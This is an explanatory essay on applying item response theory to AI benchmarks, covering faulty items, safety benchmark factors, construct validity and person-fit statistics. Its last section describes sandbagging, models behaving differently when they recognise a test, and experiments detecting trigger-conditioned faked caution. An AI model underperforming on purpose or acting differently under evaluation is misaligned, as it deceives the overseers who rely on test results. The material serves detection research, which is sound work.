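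The paper's own rankings suggest that its estimator did not separate faulty questions from hard ones. Benchmarks that were harder on average had lower ceilings, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across the 11 benchmarks. The audit flagged only six of 165 GPQA Diamond items, and only one of those six was among the 200 most suspicious.

The same confusion weakens the claim that the items are too easy, because the estimator may have given unsolved items a low ceiling instead of a high difficulty. The evidence that GSM8K and ARC are saturated is more convincing, because strong models already solved most of their items.

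### Sound questions that look faulty

A question can have negative discrimination because one of its wrong answers is plausible. Weak models guess among the options and are sometimes right, while stronger models have learned enough to favor the plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel think this explains the negative discrimination of the six GPQA Diamond items. They counted all six as sound because experts had written and checked the questions, although some of the answer keys could still be wrong.

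A second ability can also cause negative discrimination. Truong and colleagues show that if items measure one ability and every curve rises with it, no two items can have a negative correlation, apart from sampling error. Negative correlations become possible when the items measure two abilities. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. If a safety test consists mostly of harmful requests, a few harmless ones will then have negative discrimination, even though they are good items.

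Sometimes the fault is in the grading. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice creams. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models that wrote prices the way the question did. Truong and colleagues had an AI system review the first 100 GSM8K questions, then checked its verdicts. They found about 30 invalid questions, 93 percent of which had grading problems.

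Translation can change the statistics too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same school mathematics problems in several languages. The correlation between items' discrimination in one language and in another averaged only 0.10. The paper concludes that discrimination depends on the wording in each language, but noisy estimates would also produce a low correlation.

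With few models, chance alone produces many false alarms. Suppose weak models have a 60 percent chance of answering a sound item correctly and strong models have an 80 percent chance. With five models of each kind, the weak group will get more right answers than the strong group 14 percent of the time. In a benchmark of 1,000 such items, about 140 would look faulty. With 50 models of each kind, about ten would.

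The audit was also less accurate with fewer models. With all 114 models, 98 percent of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong answer keys. This fell to 90 percent with 29 models and 71 percent with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models, and drawing them from at least ten organisations because models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

### Faults that the statistics miss

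If every model gives the same result on an item, those results can't determine the item's discrimination. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) found that 4 percent of its items had this problem, and that all models failed about 16 percent of the items from the reading benchmark NewsQA.

Items that every model gets wrong can be the most suspect. Before fitting their response model, Land and Bikel removed 27 items on which every general-purpose model's answer differed from the key. They inspected these items by hand and judged that 22 had wrong keys and the other five had no clear best answer.

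Item statistics miss a wrong answer key when all the strong models make the same mistake as the question's writer or have memorised the wrong answer from leaked data. The models are marked correct, so the item looks easy and sound. Only someone who checks the question itself can find such errors.

### Cheaper checks

An evaluator can look for faulty items without fitting a response model. The usual check is to correlate models' results on an item with their scores on the rest of the test, as in the invented table. Land and Bikel compared several methods using the same GPT-5.4 labels.

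| How the method ranks items | Wrong keys in top 100 | Wrong keys in top 200 | Wrong or unclear in top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Failures by the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the test | 98% | 88% | 67% |
| Low discrimination in a plain 2PL | 95% | 72.5% | 71% |
| Failures by all models | 80% | 73.5% | 66% |

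For a short review, the simple correlation did as well as the best method and better than ordinary 2PL discrimination. On longer lists, counting the failures of the ten strongest models did nearly as well as the best method, finding only seven fewer wrong keys in the top 200. The four-parameter method is worth the extra effort mainly when reviewers plan to read several hundred items and have answers from many models.

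Truong and colleagues also used simple statistics, ranking the items in each of nine benchmarks by the average correlation between results on that item and results on every other item. Human reviewers, including doctors for the medical questions, then checked the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark. They confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 on the benchmark where the method worked best. Their verdicts are stronger evidence than the audit's AI labels. But faults are common in some of these benchmarks, and at the rate found in the first 100 GSM8K questions, a random 50 would include about 15 faulty questions.

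For a small test, counting how many models answered each question correctly may be enough to find faulty questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two with wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam. The others were hard, needed an image, or depended on another question that the models had not seen.

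### Why not delete them automatically?

Deleting all 874 items flagged in the audit would have removed about 166 that the judge considered sound. Strong models tend to fail the flagged items, so deleting the sound ones would raise those models' scores and hide real weaknesses. If the items measure a second ability, deleting them would also narrow what the benchmark covers.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) tried removing up to 20 percent of items based on their discrimination and found no benefit. One of the GSM8K items with the lowest discrimination is about two relay runners, and its wording seems sound. Aaron runs twice as fast as Vanessa, covers half her distance and takes 16 minutes, so Vanessa needs 64 minutes to run her four miles.

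Land and Bikel say a high score on their measure identifies "a review queue and not a relabeling". That seems the right use for all of these statistics. Reviewers should start with the most suspicious items, read each question alongside several models' answers, and add to the queue the items that every model failed. They should also read a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many faults they have missed.

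Many faulty items are worth repairing. A reviewer can correct the answer key or make the grader accept a correct answer such as "$7.00", and the evaluator can then re-mark the existing answers without rerunning any model. If a question proves sound but has negative discrimination, it should stay in the benchmark and count towards raw accuracy. The evaluator can leave it out of the ability estimate, because a right answer would lower the model's estimated ability.

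## What does the ability number measure, and is it one thing or several?

If strong models fail a sound item more often than weak ones, the benchmark may be measuring a second ability. The usual response models can't represent a second ability because they describe each AI model with a single number. An evaluator who reports a mathematics ability of 1.2 assumes that one number fits the answers well enough, that it means the same thing for every model, and that it measures mathematics. Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. For example, if every question demanded a strict output format and the models differed mainly in following it, one number could fit the answers very well but would measure formatting.

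### Two abilities in one test

A multidimensional response model gives each AI model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the 2PL becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

where d sets how easy the item is. In this invented test, θ₁ is mathematics, θ₂ is reading, and d is zero for every item.

| Item | a₁ | a₂ | Model A (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1) | Model B (θ₁ = −1, θ₂ = 1) | Model C (both 0) |
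|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Question on a passage | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Word problem | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If half the items are equations and half are passage questions, all three models average 50 percent despite their very different strengths. With 80 equations and 20 passage questions, the averages are 73, 27 and 50 percent, so the score mostly reflects mathematics.

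On the word problem, model A's skill in mathematics makes up for its poor reading. The formula always allows this kind of compensation, which may be unrealistic if a model that misreads a problem has no chance of solving it.

The data also don't determine what the abilities are. We could replace mathematics and reading with each model's overall level, (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, and the gap between its two abilities, (θ₁ − θ₂)/2. An equation would then have a discrimination of 2 on both level and gap, and a word problem would have a discrimination of 2 on level alone, but every predicted chance of a correct answer would stay the same. Researchers usually choose the version in which each item depends on as few abilities as possible, then name the abilities by reading the items.

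Researchers often use factor analysis to decide how many abilities they need to explain test scores. It looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between the scores. Each test has a loading, which in the one-factor case is its correlation with the factor. If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, the correlation between each pair should be the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor explains 65 percent of the variation in scores, which is the average of the squared loadings.

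Suppose that two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, two reading tests also correlate at 0.8, and each mathematics test correlates with each reading test at 0.2. No set of loadings on a single factor can produce that pattern, so the analysis needs a second factor.

### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each of their eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of 134 models. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. A common fit index was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, and the usual threshold is 0.95.

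The clearest finding is that models that did well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests also did well on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89) but tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. OR-Bench-Hard's correlations with the other two benchmarks were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that becomes readier to refuse would therefore probably score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard.

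| Factor, as the researchers name it | Benchmarks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity score, trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

The other two factors are harder to interpret. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet those five are spread over all three factors. The grouping follows the type of grader more closely. All four benchmarks in the first factor use language models as graders, and both in the third use string matching, which looks for set phrases. If some models' wording suits a particular grader, benchmarks that share that grader will correlate for that reason alone.

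Regrading all the answers with one method would show how much of this structure is real. The opposition between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would probably remain, because most refusals are easy for any competent grader to recognise.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional response models directly to 5,055 items. Adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fitting. A third helped about half as much, and a fourth helped little. Two abilities scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion and say they can't clearly choose between two and three.

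The percentages describe this set of benchmarks, not safety in general. If the set had contained six truthfulness benchmarks and two refusal benchmarks, the largest factor would probably have been truthfulness.

Opposed benchmarks also make an average harder to estimate. The researchers used 25 random items to estimate how models rank on the average of all eight benchmarks, and the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.65 with the full ranking. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any method of choosing items gave.

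They call averages of opposed benchmarks incoherent, which seems too strong. A developer may want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and a plain average of the two scores rewards both. Reversing one benchmark's scores makes the average easier to estimate, but it then gives credit for refusing everything. Their advice to report the abilities separately avoids the choice between these averages.

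*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* calls validity checks between safety benchmarks ill-posed because the benchmarks target different harms. But the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench suggests that some pairs are similar enough for such checks.

### Safety and reasoning together

*BenchMIRT*, a September 2026 study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fitted a multidimensional response model to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 items. Six benchmarks tested general reasoning and ten came from Ai2's safety suite. The method had no information about which was which, but it found two main dimensions that matched general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two dimensions.

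The result is reassuring but not surprising, given that mix of benchmarks. The benchmarks that didn't fit their category are more informative. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, depended much more on reasoning. To answer one of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, the model has to keep track of who is who and use only the evidence given. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading or reasoning as well as bias.

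WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also tracked reasoning more than safety, but models that reasoned better tended to score lower. This is because Ai2 counts refusing or failing to supply the knowledge as the desired result. A weak model can therefore look safe on WMDP just because it doesn't know the answers.

Some benchmarks mixed questions that measured safety to different degrees. HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests depended on safety, but its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, depended on it much less. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning.

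The two studies found different dimensions mainly because they used different benchmarks. Factor methods can only find abilities that the items test and that vary across the models in the data. The safety study had no reasoning benchmarks, so its factors separated kinds of safety behaviour. In Ai2's data, the main division was between safety and reasoning, and distinctions within safety would have required more dimensions. The studies also chose their axes differently, and one started from benchmark abilities while the other started from single items.

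Ai2's safety dimension may largely measure the same thing as the safety study's refusal strictness, since HarmBench is prominent in both and tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) also reward refusing. The main puzzle is that answering harmless prompts went with better reasoning in Ai2's data but with weaker refusal in the safety study. Both could be true if telling a harmless request from a harmful one takes reasoning, though a set of benchmarks without reasoning tests couldn't reveal that.

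### What a fit statistic can show

Researchers can also check how well a given response model, with one ability or several, reproduces the data. Li and colleagues did this for ATLAS, metabench and tinyBenchmarks. They used M₂, which measures the gaps between observed and predicted results for single items and pairs of items, and converted it into the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA:

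RMSEA = √((M₂ − df) / (df × N))

Here N is the number of models and df is the number of independent comparisons left after fitting. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.05 is good, 0.05 to 0.08 is acceptable, and above 0.10 is poor.

| Benchmark | ATLAS | metabench |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.069 | 0.139 |
| HellaSwag | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| ARC | 0.060 | 0.081 |

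ATLAS fitted all five benchmarks acceptably or well. Its fit was clearly better than metabench's on TruthfulQA and ARC, and about equal on the others.

For tinyBenchmarks, the reported fit values run from 364 to 647. It was calibrated on 395 models, so even the lowest value would mean that M₂ was about 50 million times the size expected under a correct response model. A numerical failure seems more likely than misfit that large. Li and colleagues attribute the result to estimating up to 15 abilities from so few models. tinyBenchmarks still predicts accuracy well, so a very poor fit statistic doesn't rule out useful forecasts.

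A good RMSEA is also weaker evidence for the response model than it seems. With 3,000 models, an RMSEA of 0.05 means that M₂ is about 8.5 times what chance alone would produce. The response model is detectably wrong, but its errors are small enough for most purposes.

ATLAS's method made a good fit easier to achieve. Before fitting, Li and colleagues removed items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1, which probably excluded some items that measure a second ability. They also fitted each benchmark in separate blocks of at least 100 items, so the fit statistic couldn't detect unexpected correlations between items in different blocks.

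Fit statistics are most useful for rejecting a response model or comparing two models on the same items. They can't show that a test measures anything, because a 2PL model with zero discrimination would fit perfectly even if every answer were an independent coin flip.

### Does the number mean the same for every model?

A response model can fit the data as a whole and still be unfair to some of the AI models. An item shows differential item functioning if models of equal ability have different chances of solving it because they belong to different groups. For example, among models with an ability of zero on the rest of the test, those trained to reason at length might solve an item 70 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The item is then about 0.85 logits easier for the first group. The groups must be matched on ability because a more able group should do better on every sound item.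 The drift in difficulty between older and newer models is the same problem, with groups defined by release date.

With small groups of models, an evaluator can detect only large shifts. Based on the standard errors for the Rasch model given earlier, 30 models per group would be enough to detect a shift of about 1.1 logits in an average item, and 100 per group would be enough to detect about 0.6. Finding no shifts with 30 models per group is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

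The best figures on how item difficulty shifts in AI benchmarks come from comparing languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. It used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable to put each language on the English scale, then tested the rest. After accounting for the overall difference between each language and English, 48 percent of the tested items on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, were significantly harder or easier than in English. On a multilingual version of MMLU, 32 percent were. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, respectively.

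These percentages exclude the stable quarter of items. If none of those items shifted, the shares of all items would still be about 36 and 24 percent. The rate was highest for Swahili, at 69 percent of the tested MMLU items. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation might affect larger ones less.

Shifts in opposite directions may cancel on a full benchmark, but they are less likely to do so in an adaptive test, which uses few items. If MGSM's shifts were random in direction and roughly normal in size, they would add an error of about 0.2 logits to a 40-item test, and the stated standard error would not include it.

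Evaluators know much less about shifts in what an ability score measures between groups of models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) sorted 37 benchmarks into six human abilities and compared this grouping with how the models' scores clustered. Some abilities appeared or disappeared between models of about 10 billion parameters and models of 10 to 20 billion. If this result holds, the same ability label may refer to different things in small and large models.

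A fuller check would test for measurement invariance, which means that models with the same ability have the same expected answers whatever their group. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out the steps. In 2PL terms, the evaluator first tests whether items have the same discriminations in both groups, then whether they also have the same difficulties. Equal discriminations are enough to compare differences within each group, but comparing models across groups also requires equal difficulties.

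### Questions that share a passage

Questions about the same passage violate the assumption of local independence, which makes the stated standard error too small. Suppose a test has 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages, and results on questions about the same passage correlate at 0.2 even among models of equal ability. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be for independent questions. The 100 questions provide about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the true standard error is about a third larger than the stated one.

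In effect, each passage adds a small ability of its own. If one passage has many questions, they may all get high discriminations because they predict one another, and an adaptive test would then tend to select them. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring the passage as one item worth up to five points, or by including a separate ability for each passage in the response model.

Less obvious connections can have the same effect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined deduction puzzles from bAbI, an early test of reasoning in text. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. Factor analysis followed by clustering divided the items into three groups, with all the items whose answer was "sheep" in one, nearly all the "wolf" items in another, and the "mouse" and "cat" items in the third.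 Models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name, so part of the variation in scores came from that habit and not from deduction.

### Can AI models use a scale made for people?

Exam boards have calibrated many items on very many people, and reusing the resulting item parameters for AI models would save a lot of work. Taschetto and Fileto did this with the ENEM, Brazil's national university admission exam, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*. They gave ten models the 2022 and 2023 exams and scored the answers with the official 3PL parameters. They then fitted a response model with four abilities, one for each subject area, to human candidates' answers and placed the AI models on that scale too.

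GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 answered almost the same share of questions correctly, about 75 percent, but GPT-4o's separate mathematics ability was −0.42 and DeepSeek R1's was 1.69.

Some of the other mathematics results are odd. The average candidate got about 34 percent of the questions right, or 15 out of 44.

| Model | Right answers in mathematics, out of 44 | Estimated mathematics ability |
|---|---|---|
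| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | −0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 9 | −0.86 |

Llama 4 Scout got fewer answers right than the average candidate, yet its estimated ability is well above average. With five options per question, guessing would give about nine right answers, so Scout's 12 are weak evidence of skill. The three-parameter logistic (3PL) model can give a candidate with fewer right answers a higher ability estimate if those answers fall on more discriminating items. But Scout's estimate is 1.4 higher than Maverick's, even though Maverick got two more answers right. A gap that large suggests either that item parameters estimated from human answers fit these models badly or that the data contain an error.

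Taschetto and Fileto did not test whether the human parameters hold for AI models. That would require calibrating the same items on many models and comparing the resulting difficulties and discriminations with the human ones. Their ten models are too few for this, even in 54 configurations.

Other work suggests that item difficulties would differ between models and people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use language models as stand-ins for human test-takers. In one, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil. In another, smaller models sometimes matched people better than larger ones. These experiments tested the slightly different question of whether models can reproduce human difficulty, but models and people can hardly share a scale if they find different items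 hard.

Signs of ability in people may not be signs of ability in AI models. Quick thinking is often taken as a sign of intelligence in people, but *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* points out that smaller language models usually run faster than larger ones without being more intelligent.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

Even a scale that fits well and works the same way for every model may not measure the ability it is named after. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that people who use a benchmark score rarely care about the particular items. They take the score as a measure of a hidden property, such as reasoning or safety. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports that interpretation.

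There is often little evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

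The critics' strongest argument is that no calculation on the response matrix alone can show what a test measures, because the matrix contains only ones and zeros. Relabelling a mathematics test as a test of formatting would leave every difficulty, discrimination, standard error and fit statistic the same. Adaptive testing could make this problem worse, because it favours the items that best measure whatever most of the test has in common. If the common factor is formatting, adaptive testing will select the items most sensitive to formatting and measure it very precisely.

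In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21 percent of benchmarks required a specific output format, which can be difficult for models in its own right. The review also cites AIME, a competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers. A response model fitted to AIME answers couldn't detect a weakness in that skill, because the data contain no questions that test it.

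*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving AI tests designed for people to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero doesn't mean that the robot is dead. In one of the paper's examples, a personality questionnaire uses answers from 1 to 5 and scores some statements in reverse. A model that always picks the same option can average near the middle of the scale, as people do (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample). The model then appears to have a human-like personality, although it is only repeating one answer.

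The 2023 study of personality tests found that language models' answers didn't fit any of the human personality models tested. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about tests of sexism, racism and morality, and recommends tests of behaviour that are closer to real use.

The objection is less damaging for mathematics or coding. An evaluator can drop the claim about a human trait and still say that one model solves more problems of a certain kind than another, though that claim covers only problems of that kind. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that tests of general AI should measure how well a system learns new skills, and that test designers' assumptions about people are hard to enforce for machines. For example, an examiner can assume that no human candidate has practised on millions of similar questions.

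### Regular performance and the effect of size

Supporters mainly reply that AI performance is regular enough to measure on a scale. Besides the shared architectures and training data described earlier, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* that results on different tasks often correlate and predict one another. Similar correlations in people led psychologists to propose a general factor of intelligence, with narrower abilities beneath it.

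Regular results are a good reason to expect a few numbers to fit the data. They may also help those numbers mean the same thing for different models, as long as the models share their methods and data. But regularity does little to show that a number measures mathematical ability, because differences in model size could produce the same pattern. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate.

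Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ran an ordinary factor analysis on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found one dominant factor, which appeared to represent model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which language model size influences several abilities, and those abilities, with some error, determine the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted better by measures that reward simplicity. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

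A correlation with model size can be legitimate, because larger models may really be better at mathematics. It becomes a problem if the mathematics and law estimates both follow size so closely that neither measures anything specific to its subject. The uniformity that Zhuang and colleagues rely on makes this more likely.

### What evidence would decide

An evaluator would need results from outside the benchmark to defend the label "mathematics". The ability estimate should predict scores on new mathematics tests with different formats and graders, which psychologists call convergent validity. It should predict scores in unrelated subjects less well, which they call discriminant validity. The evaluator has to account for model size in both comparisons.

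In an invented example, a mathematics estimate correlates at 0.80 with a new mathematics test and at 0.65 with a law test, and model size correlates at 0.75 with the estimate and with both tests. Among models of the same size, the estimate's correlation would be about 0.54 with the mathematics test and 0.20 with the law test. That pattern would support calling it a mathematics estimate. If both correlations fell to nearly zero, the estimate would be little more than a measure of model size.

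The item-level study that examined bAbI also tried a check of this kind on MMLU-Pro. It found four factors that seemed to reflect types of reasoning more than school subjects. The researchers expected the factor for formal, multi-step problems to correlate with both GPQA and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and a factor for applied judgment to correlate more with GPQA, and the results broadly agreed. GPT-5 suggested the factors' names from the items with the largest loadings, and the researchers treat the findings as descriptive. ATLAS found a higher correlation between two mathematics tests, which is the same type of evidence but would be more informative alongside correlations with unrelated subjects.

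AI researchers can also run experiments that would be impossible with people. They can train a copy of a model on algebra and see whether its mathematics estimate rises while its law estimate stays the same. If they change only the output format, the mathematics estimate should hardly move. They can test a safety scale by training a model to refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and if its estimated safety rises, the scale measures strictness.

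The most demanding test of ability estimates is whether they predict how well models perform in real use. An evaluator could record the ability estimates, raw accuracy and size of several dozen models before the models start a new kind of work. If the ability estimates predict success on that work better than accuracy and size do, they measure something useful, even if "ability" is a slightly wrong name for it. If they don't, a good fit to the benchmark is only a weak reason to prefer them.

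## Can answer patterns reveal leaked questions, deliberate underperformance or a swapped model?

A response model can fit most AI models well and still give a misleading ability estimate for one of them, for instance because that model has memorised some answers or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Person-fit statistics are designed to flag such cases by measuring how closely a test-taker's pattern of answers matches what the response model predicts for its estimated ability.

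In this invented example, three models take six items, all with a discrimination of 1. Each model gets three items right, so the Rasch model estimates each model's ability as 0.

| Difficulty b | Chance at θ = 0 | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
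| Person-fit (l_z) | | 0.91 | −0.49 | −3.29 |

Model Z failed the easiest item and passed the hardest. Its answers are about 400 times less probable than model X's. In the Rasch model, this ratio is the same at every ability level, so a different ability estimate would not explain Z's answers.

The last row of the table shows l_z, one of the most popular person-fit statistics. It takes the logarithm of the probability of the model's answers, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides the difference by its standard deviation. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes it in a form equivalent to

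l_z = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − Pᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)), where wᵢ = ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))

The weight w is positive for items the model is likely to pass, negative for items it is likely to fail, and zero for items it has an even chance of passing. The six weights here are 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. For model Z, the numerator is −4.70 and the denominator is 1.43, which gives −3.29. A large negative value means the answers are surprising.

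### Setting the threshold

Evaluators have to estimate ability from the same answers they use to compute l_z, and the estimate fits those answers slightly too well. As a result, l_z varies less than a standard normal variable, and a threshold of −1.645, which is meant to flag about 5 percent of ordinary test-takers, flags too few. Sinharay corrects this by subtracting a term from the variance.

The correction is zero in the six-item example because the difficulties are symmetrical around the models' ability, but it can be large for strong models. Suppose a long test has items with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2. At an ability of 2, the correct variance is about 36 percent of the uncorrected one. Without the correction, the usual threshold would flag about 0.3 percent of ordinary models instead of 5 percent and miss many unusual ones.

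*On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic* found in simulations that the statistic's power to detect unusual patterns depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. Items that a model has an even chance of solving have no weight in the statistic, and an adaptive test chooses items close to that point. Van Krimpen-Stoop (2006), in *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT*, notes that the distributions of existing person-fit statistics do not apply to adaptive tests, and proposes new statistics for them. An evaluator who adds some random items to an adaptive test to check the calibration could also use them to check person fit.

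### Leaked questions

A model that has seen some hard items in training may pass them while failing easier ones. Zhuang and colleagues suggest flagging that pattern, and also look for signs of leaks in the item parameters. If weak models have memorised the answer to an item, they will get it right more often than their ability predicts, which should raise the item's guessing parameter.

They tested this on three benchmarks: MATH, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and RAFT (text classification). They split each benchmark in half and simulated a leak in one half by putting answers or hints in the prompt. In all three, the estimated guessing parameters were significantly higher for the leaked half.

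This shows that the guessing parameter responds to a strong, known leak. Real leaks are usually weaker, because a model can copy an answer from its prompt much more easily than recall a question from its training data. The researchers also knew which half had leaked. On a real benchmark, a high guessing parameter may only mean that the wrong options are implausible.

The guessing parameter also describes the item, not any one model. Suppose weak models have a 25 percent chance of answering a four-option item correctly, and a 95 percent chance once they have seen it. The item's guessing parameter rises only to about 0.29 if 5 percent of the weak calibrating models have seen it, and to 0.60 if half have. If every calibrating model has seen it, nearly all of them answer correctly, and a leaked item looks the same as an easy one in the data.

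That last case may be common, because popular benchmarks have been public for years and many models train on overlapping data. Items that nearly every model used for calibration has memorised get low difficulty estimates, so the next model that has memorised them looks normal. A model that had never seen them would fail items rated as easy, and person-fit statistics might flag it instead.

Tests of people have a similar problem. In *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, Braeken and van Laar (2025) point out that evaluators usually calibrate on data that include the test-takers they want to catch, which distorts the standard for a normal pattern. They propose fitting two groups at once, one that follows the response model and one that answers at random, and then computing the odds that each test-taker belongs to the second group. A version that detects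 leaked questions would still need some models that had not seen them.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) also assumes that the auditor has a clean reference, meaning they know how the model would perform on unseen items. Suppose a model solves 50 percent of unseen items and 90 percent of leaked ones. If a tenth of the benchmark has leaked, the model's accuracy rises to 54 percent. An auditor who knows the 50 percent rate would need about 960 items for an 80 percent chance of detecting the leak, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, or fewer than 40 items if half the benchmark had leaked. Without knowing that rate, the auditor could not tell that 54 percent was too high, however many items the benchmark had.

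Auditors can also search for the questions online. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found 45 percent of its MMLU sample on the web. Ten models averaged 85 percent accuracy on those questions and 75 percent on the rest. But on eight of the 12 benchmarks studied, accuracy was slightly lower on the questions found online, and removing all of them left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Many of the online copies were study aids such as flashcards, which may favour standard and therefore easier questions, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap on MMLU.

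Agreement with faulty answer keys is a stronger clue, because a model is unlikely to agree with wrong keys often unless it has learned from the benchmark or similar data. Land and Bikel found this pattern in one reward model, a type of model that scores other models' responses. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78 percent of the keys they had detected as wrong in preference benchmarks, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Its developers had trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks' sources. They may instead have tuned the model or its data too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel say the answers alone can't show which explanation is right. Evaluators who correct a wrong key should probably keep a record of the old one for such checks.

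### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. One way to detect it comes from clinical neuropsychology and needs no response model. A person who knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions should still get about 25 right by guessing, and has only about a 1 percent chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score well below chance therefore suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

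*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that had been told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always picks the second option scores about 25 percent, the same as random guessing.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 items from HarmBench. They told models to be especially cautious because the models were being evaluated. In some runs this instruction applied to every item, and in others only to one category of harm or to prompts containing a trigger phrase. They call this sandbagging, but caution raises a model's score on HarmBench. The experiment therefore tests whether auditors can detect a model that is faking safety, and gives only indirect evidence about detecting a model that hides its skill at mathematics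 or hacking.

They set the l_z threshold at −0.87, so that 10 percent of 171 ordinary models fell below it. Using real models was sensible, because assuming a normal distribution would have given a threshold of −1.28.

| Where the behaviour changed | Runs flagged by person-fit | Typical change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| One category of harm, or after a trigger phrase | 57 of 61 (93%) | 0.24 to 0.35 logits |
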